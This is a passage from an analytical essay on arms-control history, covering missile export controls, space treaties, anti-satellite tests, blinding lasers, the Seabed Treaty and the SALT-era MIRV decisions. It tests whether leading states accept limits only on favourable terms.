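American policy was that new members without recognised nuclear-weapon status should give up missiles above the threshold. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* and Bowen's history show how much the terms varied:

| State | Joined | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Scrapped its Condor II missile and was left without a satellite launcher |
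| Brazil | 1995 | Abandoned its military missile projects but kept its satellite launcher |
| South Africa | 1995 | Had already ended its launcher programme |
| Russia | 1995 | Cut back the Indian deal and kept its whole missile arsenal |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Kept the Scud missiles that Washington had wanted it to give up |
| South Korea | 2001 | Could build missiles of up to 300 kilometres, instead of 180 |
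| India | 2016 | Kept its missiles |

The states with more to offer, or more missiles already built, generally got better terms. Timing also mattered, because the Clinton administration decided only in September 1993, too late for Argentina, that new members could keep civilian rocket programmes and might buy parts for them. Some critics in Washington said this turned the regime into a "missile supermarket". Bowen compares the policy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain over civilian technology. But rockets had no inspection system like the one for reactors, and a RAND study for the Pentagon concluded that no such system could stop launcher technology from reaching missile programmes.

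China asked for membership in 2004. It had resisted the rules at first, and its foreign minister said in 1991 that countries absent from the negotiations should not have to accept the obligations. In 1992 it promised to observe the guidelines in return for the United States lifting sanctions, then threatened to withdraw that September when Washington decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. By 2004 it had stopped selling complete missile systems and tightened its export laws, but the members turned it down because Chinese firms were still supplying missile programmes in countries such as North Korea. Their reason was fair, but the refusal left a major supplier outside a group that depends on suppliers acting together.

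### Which programmes stopped?

The regime's clearest success was stopping the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. In 1988 American intelligence learned that the aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. West European firms provided much of the technology, even though several of their governments belonged to the regime. The United States cut off exports to one Italian company involved until Italy dealt with the problem. Argentina abandoned the missile by 1991, which Bowen attributes to the embargo and American pressure.

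The Arms Control Association also lists missile or launcher programmes that Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended, and says Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the regime. Other motives also played a part. South Africa, for instance, had concluded that it could not build satellite launchers at a competitive price, an argument American officials had been pressing on it.

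Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and India continued their missile programmes, and all four have deployed missiles that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. North Korea sold Scuds and the means of making them to Iran and Syria. It needed the income, and American sanctions hardly hurt it because it had little trade with the West to lose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation*, by the mid-1990s North Korea was the only major missile exporter that had not declared support for the regime, but it could keep several buyers supplied on its own.

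Most of the countries that stopped their missile programmes depended on American trade or protection, as did most of those that gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure. The regime probably worked by making missile projects slower and more expensive, which was decisive only where a government had other reasons to quit.

A 1995 intelligence estimate offers a rough test of the regime's effect. It forecast that over the next 15 years no country beyond the major nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States, partly because of the regime. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, objected that the estimate put "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement. The forecast held, since North Korea did not test a missile with that range until 2017, though its poverty probably contributed as much as the export controls did.

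### A code for everyone

In November 2002 the members promoted a wider agreement, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. It is open to all states and covers their own missiles as well as their exports. Participants promise to show restraint in developing missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, to reduce them where possible, to share information about their programmes each year, and to give notice before each launch. The promises are voluntary, and the code does not ban any missiles.

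By 2021, 143 states had joined the code, four times as many as belonged to the export regime. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan had not, and neither had Brazil, which worried about the effect on its space programme. The code answers part of the complaint about discrimination because its commitments are the same for every member, but they are modest. The rules that withhold technology remained in the smaller export regime.

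### Rereading the rules for drones

The 1987 threshold also covers large drones. The American Reaper, which can carry weapons and stay in the air for many hours, falls in Category I along with ballistic missiles. From 2017 the United States proposed that its partners relax the guidelines for some drones, and it revised the proposals several times in response to objections. In July 2020 it announced, without its partners' agreement, that it would treat certain drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

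Christopher Ford, the official responsible, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that the regime was "gravely out of date" for many drones, which met its technical definition without posing the kind of nuclear threat it was meant to address. That is reasonable for slow aircraft that air defences can shoot down, but commercial competition was also a motive, and officials said so openly five years later. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the change would make the United States the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters expected the change to clear the way for selling more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

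In 1987 Washington treated missiles and drones separately from aircraft, where it had sales to protect. Once it had drones to sell and competitors selling them, it began treating drones like aircraft. China had complained about the distinction between missiles and aircraft for decades. The change needed no vote because each member interprets the guidelines for itself. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* proposes going further and treating the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as part of the solution to current security problems. Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles.

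This is good evidence for the terms claim, though the leaders no longer control the market. The United States and Iran account for 86 per cent of military drone exports, according to SIPRI figures in Udinmwen's *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (2026). Most American deliveries went to Ukraine and most of Iran's to Russia. A further American rule of 14 August 2026 raised the flight time at which stricter controls apply to smaller drones from 30 minutes to three hours. Hobbyists can now get technology that once belonged to specialist manufacturers, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026).

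China now uses export controls against the United States. On 5 August 2026 it ordered case-by-case reviews of drones, key components and related technology bound for the United States, citing its non-proliferation obligations as one reason (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026).

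## Do the rules for outer space fit the pattern?

Governments first agreed on a rule about weapons in space in October 1963, six years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had done so. The United States gave its allies a share in the first worldwide satellite network when none of them could have built one, and later accepted a minority of the votes. There is still no treaty on weapons that destroy satellites, more than sixty years after the first tests.

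### No bombs in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging or destroying eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, traces the ban on nuclear weapons in space to White House arguments around that time. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, on condition that the United Nations could verify it. But a secret committee unanimously advised President Kennedy against any ban. Its members worried that foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, and knew the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit.

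Kennedy overruled them. He asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects", and told his officials to work out what American intelligence could see on its own. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of a demand for inspection. Garthoff said there would be none, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit.

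The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made the ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space binding. Article IV, in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, forbids states to put these weapons in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space, and bans military bases on the Moon. Article II bars states from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory, a principle the General Assembly had declared in December 1963. When the treaty was signed, robotic probes had landed on the Moon, but no person had.

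Neither side gave up much by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. A bomb in low orbit comes within reach of a given target only occasionally, while a missile in a silo is always ready. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that American officials reasoned in December 1966 that a single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to matter would be extremely hard to hide. The ban fits Coe and Vaynman's model well, in which even weak detection is enough for a deal when cheating would gain a state little.

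The treaty fits Vaynman and Volpe's account less well. They credit it partly to American intelligence's ability to tell scientific satellites from possible weapons. Yet an American memo of February 1967 admitted that a disguised weapon could be impossible to identify, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had complained the year before that the country could not verify the ban. The Americans could, however, count satellites. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said in 1963 that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to orbit small nuclear weapons for missile defence. Wiesner objected that large fleets of legitimate nuclear satellites would remove the only check on the arrangement.

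Each government also had reason to fear that the other would be first to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. American policy in 1963 was to keep such weapons out of orbit for as long as the Soviet Union did, and to seek a tacit or negotiated ban. Officials in Washington expected that orbital bombers would lead to the development of weapons to destroy them, and then of countermeasures against those weapons.

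The resolution also committed the United States to little. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the October meeting that they were starting at "the bottom of the ladder" of obligations, since a General Assembly resolution was not binding. The American statement supporting it would leave room to reopen the question of inspection or to withdraw. Kennedy liked using a resolution partly because it did not involve Congress. The superpowers also did not fully control the matter, because Mexico and Canada were likely to introduce a resolution whether or not Washington did. By then the Soviets seemed to be tacitly accepting spy satellites and launching their own, which removed the CIA's one objection.

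Both governments then kept satellite inspections out of the treaty. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if the treaty would require access to satellites. Members may visit each other's stations on the Moon, but no member may demand to inspect a spacecraft in orbit, where most of the danger is.

### Were the leaders already ahead?

The ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit does not fit the claim that controls come only after the leading states have the capability. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could probably both have built an orbital bomb, but neither had demonstrated one, so the ban was preventive. They were the only countries that could launch satellites, which explains why they could settle the text between themselves and plan to turn aside other countries' amendments. But Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not let them keep anything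 that it denies to others, and it has no equivalent of the 1967 cutoff in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a weak counterexample, though, because the two governments hardly wanted such weapons. Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, told the October meeting that nobody had a clear idea why the United States needed to keep open the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty also did not restrict anything that the superpowers relied on, including spy satellites and missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or the two American programmes for shooting down satellites with nuclear missiles launched from the ground.

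The rule about the Moon is better evidence against the terms claim. The United States landed people there two and a half years after the treaty opened for signature, but the treaty barred it from claiming any territory. In January 1967, however, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of getting there first, so the rule protected each of them in case the other did.

### A missile that went part of the way round

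In November 1967, a month after the treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union had tested a missile that seemed to violate it. The missile could send a warhead of two to three megatons along an orbital path over the southern hemisphere and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The warhead would have approached the United States from the south, away from the early-warning radars.

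McNamara argued that the tests were legal because they had carried no warhead, the test vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid developing a weapon. Some members of Congress were angry, and State Department officials pointed out that nothing in the text limited the ban to full orbits. The department lost the argument and later went further than McNamara, holding that even a real warhead would not have broken the treaty because the ban covered weapons stationed in space more or less permanently.

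The Space Review attributes this reading mainly to Washington's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was a far higher priority for Washington. That seems right, since the two governments had presented identical drafts of that treaty only in August. The Soviet Union went on to deploy the missile in ground silos. The ban on orbital weapons survived, but as soon as one of the leading states wanted a weapon close to what the ban prohibited, the other helped to narrow it.

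In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which President Putin denied. That April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty, and China abstained. The officials of 1966 had accepted a ban they could not fully check because they judged that one hidden bomb aimed at cities would change little. But Porteous cites a Pentagon agency's finding that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks or months, and about 90 per cent of satellites are in low orbit. Counting satellites no longer protects against this threat, because one bomb would be enough.

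### Sixty per cent of the votes, then forty

The United States was behind in the space race in the early 1960s but ahead in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, Kennedy asked his aides what the country could do to win. They recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite communications system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European governments set up Intelsat to own and run that system.

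Intelsat was mostly a joint business but partly a control regime. Its members agreed to a single global system, and the first agreement did not allow regional rivals. Members put in capital, received a return and paid for what they used. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data, and could own their ground stations.

The American government could have built a satellite communications system alone, but it decided to share one before consulting any partner. It wanted a quick win over Moscow, and it wanted influence in developing countries, which imposing a system from Washington would have undermined. It also needed other countries' consent, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. The likely alternative was a private monopoly under the telephone company AT&T, which would have served only the rich countries. So the United States shared partly because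 its lead was worth more with partners, which is not true of most weapons.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | At most 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT, a private American company set up under an act of Congress | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
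| Regional systems | Not allowed | Possible through a set procedure |

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam. Newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes between them.

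Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent together, so the Americans needed at least some European votes. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the American votes plus 8.5 per cent were enough for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

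In return for quick agreement on these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. It expected the permanent terms to be less favourable to it, and they were. In 1964 European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. That was changing by the time the new terms took effect in 1973, and domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat during the 1970s. The final conference could also amend unresolved parts of the text by a two-thirds majority, so the United States' large share of the traffic did not give it control of the outcome.

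According to the shifting-power argument, a rising state will not stay bound by a deal that reflects its old weakness. Intelsat's founders addressed this by setting their agreement to expire. The Europeans could accept a poor share because they knew they would get another chance to negotiate, and the Americans got eight years of control, long enough to reach worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. The United States wrote favourable terms, as the terms claim predicts, but did not lock them in. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, each nuclear power that belongs to it can block any amendment.

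### Who would share the Moon?

In 1979 the General Assembly adopted an agreement on the Moon that went beyond the Outer Space Treaty. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to setting up an international regime for mining them once mining was about to become feasible. The regime was to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

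The Moon Agreement was adopted in 1979, before anyone was mining the Moon. But the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed it, and India and France signed but never ratified it. Fewer than twenty states are parties to it.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up territorial claims that either might have lost to the other. By 1979 it was clear who could reach the Moon, and the Moon Agreement would have required those countries to share future profits with states that had taken no part. Intelsat also shared profits, but in proportion to what members paid in, and it awarded contracts to firms that could compete on price and quality. Leading states seem willing to accept an early rule when they do not know who would gain without it, but not when they expect to be the ones who gain.

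### Shooting at satellites

The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid attacks on satellites with conventional weapons. The United States first tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1959, followed by the Soviet Union in 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*. Satellites are also vulnerable to jammers, lasers and other satellites, but the tests that do the most harm to everybody use a ground-launched missile to shatter the target. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

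Debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit much longer at greater heights. China hit its satellite at 865 kilometres and left some 3,000 pieces that will stay up for decades. The next year the Americans shot one down at about 250 kilometres, where most debris falls back within weeks or months.

No country destroyed a satellite in a weapons test between 1985 and 2007. For part of that time, Congress banned American tests against objects in space as long as Moscow did not test either. Set (2019), in *India's Space Power*, notes that the decline of Russian military space activity after the Cold War left the United States dominant, and that Washington often saw UN proposals on space weapons as harmful to American interests. This counts against the claim that a lead causes states to accept controls. The United States was far ahead for more than fifteen years, with its main rival unable to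 compete, and its lead gave it a reason to refuse new rules.

### Why India tested in 2019

On 27 March 2019 India destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Many commentators said it wanted to test before the countries that had already tested anti-satellite weapons could agree to ban further tests. India had already missed the cutoff date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Eight years before India's 2019 anti-satellite test, Gopalaswamy and Kampani (2011) reported in *Piggybacking Anti-Satellite Technologies on Ballistic Missile Defense* that many Indian strategic analysts already wanted a full test, because they feared a space regime that would, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, draw a new line between haves and have-nots. The government's scientists were less keen because they thought India's missile-defence work already covered much of the technology, and they worried about debris.

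On the day India tested an anti-satellite weapon, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi published *Having Tested Its ASAT Capability, India Should Help Shape Global Space Norms* in The Wire. She wrote that the three countries that had already shown this capability "could easily" have agreed on a ban that shut India out.

Indian officials did not give this motive. The Consulate General of India in Shanghai's *Frequently Asked Questions on Mission Shakti* (2019), which gives the foreign ministry's answers, says that India wanted to verify that it could protect its satellites, and that it tested when it did because its scientists had become confident of success. The document comes closest to the other motive when it says that India expected to help draft future international law on weapons in space, citing its standing as a leading space power with "proven"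 technology. DRDO's *Anti-Satellite Missile* (2020), the defence research agency's account for young readers, describes the purpose as protecting India's satellites through deterrence.

Most outside experts see China as the main reason for India's anti-satellite test. Tellis (2019), in *India's ASAT Test*, says that China's 2007 test "precipitated entirely" the Indian one, but he also lists India's wish to show the capability before any ban on destructive tests took effect. Set calls China the clearest driver and the UN talks another factor.

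The dates support that ranking. The project got official approval in late 2016. A group of government experts was meeting in Geneva to discuss an arms race in space at the time of the test, but the General Assembly created the group only in December 2017, so it cannot have prompted the decision to build the weapon. No ban was close either. In 2015 the United States had declined to propose even a moratorium on tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Indian ASAT Test Raises Space Risks*.

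India's later conduct also fits poorly with the idea that it was simply racing to test before a ban. When the General Assembly called for an end to destructive tests in 2022, India abstained even though it had already tested. It may have been holding out for the wider treaty on space weapons that it says it wants, so the vote is weak evidence.

Fear of a ban was probably a real but secondary motive for India's test. China's test explains why India wanted the weapon. Fear of exclusion helps to explain why India hit a satellite in public instead of keeping the weapon in reserve, although Tellis thinks a real collision was also the only demonstration that would convince Beijing. India's analysts had concluded from the nuclear cutoff that a capability counts for little in law until a country has demonstrated it. A rule that exempts countries that have already tested gives others a reason to test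 before it takes effect, and even the expectation of such a rule may be enough to prompt a test.

### Two offers nobody accepted

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, and seven people on the International Space Station took shelter from the debris. Five months later Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on every state to do the same. It passed 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against it. About three dozen countries have made the pledge, but Congress has never written the American pledge into law, so any president can drop it.

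The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not carried out such a test since 2008, and it can maintain the capability in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile-defence interceptors use the same motors, guidance and payloads as anti-satellite missiles. A satellite can also be an easier target than a warhead because it follows a predictable path. This fits the terms claim, but Russia and China had also tested, and a ban would have protected their position against newcomers just as well. They rejected it because they were more concerned about what the United States might put in orbit.

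Russia and China's own offer is a treaty banning weapons placed in space, which they first proposed in 2008, a year after China's anti-satellite test. As Set points out, it would still allow weapons fired at satellites from the ground, which would favour Russia and China over the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* concludes from both offers that each side proposes binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. The title refers to the American plan for missile interceptors in orbit, which Russia and China named in May 2025 as the kind of threat their treaty would stop.

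In July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group that the Outer Space Treaty was "essential and sufficient" and that bans on technologies were unworkable. On 14 September the secretary of the air force, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, but not what they do. Russia replied that there was still time to stop an arms race (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026). But a ban on weapons in orbit would now require the United States to give up weapons it has deployed. If Sean Watts is right that armed forces resist limits on weapons they have already built into their operations, the best time to agree on a ban has passed.

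## Which weapons were limited before anyone relied on them?

Governments have limited several weapons that were still designs or prototypes, or that had proved expensive and disappointing. The superpowers gave up little by banning nuclear weapons in orbit, because neither much wanted them there. It is less clear what the leading states gave up in the other early limits.

### Lasers that blind

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the request, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The Committee then held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and lawyers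 between 1989 and 1991.

Sceptics of a ban on blinding lasers argued that a soldier would rather be blind than dead. Human Rights Watch replied in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that the enemy would probably shoot a blinded soldier anyway, and that about half of those wounded in modern war return to duty within fifty days, while blindness is permanent.

The chance to negotiate came almost by accident, when France asked in 1993 for a review of the UN convention on conventional weapons to deal with landmines. Sweden pressed until the plans for the review left room for other weapons.

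By then, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons and had at least five prototypes, two of which it had sent to the Gulf War but not used. It therefore had the capability, but no army had fielded such weapons in significant numbers.

In January 1995 the American delegation was the only one to oppose any new rule. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a laser at an arms fair in the Philippines as a way to injure enemy eyes. Doswald-Beck thinks the advertisement helped the campaign, because governments could no longer believe that the weapons were far off. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the United States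 would support a ban.

The protocol of October 1995 bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. It does not ban making or owning them, partly because some delegations thought such a ban would require inspections. Range-finders remain legal, as do lasers aimed at optical equipment, although a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded his policy to protect every existing American programme.

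The Pentagon did more than the text required. On 5 October, as delegates settled the wording, it ordered the army to stop the rifle laser. The plan had been to buy about 2,500 of them. The Pentagon said it hoped to prevent the spread of a dangerous new weapon. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser as well.

This was a real concession, but the United States gave up fairly little. Human Rights Watch had concluded from interviews inside the programmes that the weapons would add little on a battlefield full of guided missiles. The United States kept the lasers that guide those missiles, and a ban made it less likely that poorer armies would get a small weapon that could blind anyone. In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch was still asking how the Pentagon would keep its new dazzling lasers from blinding people.

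### Missiles on the ocean floor

Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed in 1967 that the seabed be kept for peaceful purposes. American officials discussed the military side of the issue in May 1968. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968) lists the weapons they would be giving up, including a missile platform that would crawl along the bottom and tunnels in the rock beneath it. None was in the Pentagon's five-year programme. One small research submarine had cost $60 million, and a working weapons system would have cost far more.

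Paul Nitze, by then deputy defence secretary, still had doubts, because the Soviet Union had more land for missiles and poorer access to the sea, so the seabed suited the United States better. The Joint Chiefs agreed in April 1969, in a paper that Ware (1969) attached to *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. They thought a treaty would clearly favour the Soviet Union, and if there had to be one, they wanted it to allow mobile systems that would exploit the American technological lead.

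The president overruled them, probably in part because of the Soviet alternative. Moscow had proposed banning all military activity on the seabed, where the United States had more installations than anyone else, including a network of listening devices that tracked submarines. A narrow treaty against nuclear weapons was the best answer. In the *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Smith, 1969), Gerard Smith told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item in the Geneva disarmament talks that looked negotiable.

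The two sides also swapped their usual positions on inspection. Moscow's draft allowed it, while the Pentagon, which had long demanded inspection in every agreement, feared having to explain its underwater equipment. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* warned Kissinger that Washington might end up asking for less inspection than the Russians would accept. The treaty opened for signature in February 1971. The treaty bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast and lets members observe each other's activities there, according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

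Nobody had tested a seabed missile base before the Seabed Treaty banned them, so the treaty is a clear exception to the claim that controls come late. Its terms also went against the side with the technological lead. But submarines could already hide missiles at sea, and the treaty did not restrict them.

### A poor defence and a good missile

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Two new technologies were, or should have been, under negotiation: systems of interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, and missiles carrying several warheads that separate and strike different targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles).

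The Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow in 1966, and President Nixon wanted an American system with up to twelve sites. His deputy defence secretary, David Packard, told the National Security Council (1969) that there was no simple rationale for going ahead. That August a proposal in Congress to stop the system failed by one vote. Defences looked like a bad investment because MIRVs let an attacker cheaply add enough warheads to overwhelm them.

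The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. Both governments were giving up an expensive system that might not have worked. The United States closed its only site in 1976 and left the treaty in 2002, when it was far ahead of Russia and wanted defences against smaller missile powers.

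MIRVs needed a limit more urgently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses all its missiles to destroy 500 silos, leaving the victim with 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Missiles on submarines would survive in either case, so a first strike would still have been close to suicide. But MIRVs gave each government more reason to fear one in a crisis, and more reason to fire early.

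A ban also had to come early to be verifiable. Each side could have used satellites and radar to check a ban on flight tests, but once testing was complete, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several. The United States first tested a MIRV in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on its land-based missile and planned 21 more within a year.

### How the United States let the chance go

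*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the MIRV decision through American records. Washington had approved the programme in 1965, partly to get through Soviet missile defences. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the American position, believed that President Johnson and Dean Rusk would have proposed banning both MIRVs and missile defences in 1968 if the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had not stopped the talks from opening. More than a year of MIRV testing followed.

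In the spring of 1969 Smith, who was to lead the American negotiators, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no defences and no MIRVs. His agency estimated that the Soviet Union might put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, enough to threaten every American silo. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the issue "we really want to hold the line on", and forbade Smith to present the plan or explore Soviet views on MIRVs. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs either.

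Congress pressed the White House to limit MIRVs, multiple warheads on a single missile that can each hit a different target. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments counted 113 sponsors of resolutions for a moratorium, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a suspension of new strategic weapons. In response, the White House offered a ban in April 1970 that it expected Moscow to refuse. The United States, which had nearly finished testing, proposed to ban tests and deployment but not production, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had tested nothing, proposed to ban production and deployment but not tests, with no inspections. American testing ended that summer, after deployment had already begun.

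The White House also needed the Soviet Union to keep some of its missile defences. In July 1970 Packard wrote that it would be easier to defend MIRVs before Congress if Moscow kept a small system. The following January, two days after Smith had urged Nixon to seek a total ban on defences, Kissinger privately offered the Soviet ambassador a deal that would let both sides keep some.

| | Missile defence | Multiple warheads |
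|---|---|---|
| State of the technology in 1969 | Costly and doubtful | Promising, and cheap for what it added |
| Who was ahead | Neither side by much | The United States, by about five years |
| What could be seen from outside | Large radars and launch sites | Flight tests, but not the finished warheads |
| Result in 1972 | Two sites each | No limit |

The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers than the United States, with 1,607 to 1,054 on land and 740 to 656 on submarines. Nixon's officials defended this by pointing to the American lead in warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700. Kissinger assured the Senate that this lead would last through the five-year agreement even if Moscow put multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) on its missiles.

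The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the United States, and began deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each, so MIRVs eventually helped it more than they helped the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, the Soviet Union was far ahead in MIRVs by the early 1980s. The United States kept its lead in total warheads for longer, but that lead did not protect its silos.

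Kissinger saw the danger of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several separately targeted warheads, before the Soviet Union first tested them. In March 1973 he told a colleague that equal numbers would not help, because "that just makes it a first strike world again". In May he asked Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In 1974 the two countries agreed to a limit of 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads each, which was far too high to remove the danger. Negotiators did not begin to reverse the build-up until the START treaty of 1991.

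### Was a ban ever possible?

In 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon doubts that Kissinger had failed to think them through. He thinks everyone involved knew what would follow and found the risk acceptable. The 1969 forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads supports Krepon, though Kissinger wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that he had doubted Soviet missiles could soon become accurate enough to threaten American silos.

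Brendan Green and Austin Long defend the decision in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), arguing that without MIRVs the nuclear balance would have seemed to tilt towards Moscow, unsettling American allies. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more American ones. These are good reasons for not giving up MIRVs unilaterally, but weaker reasons for refusing a mutual ban, especially one combined with Smith's freeze on launchers, which would have stopped the Soviet build-up too.

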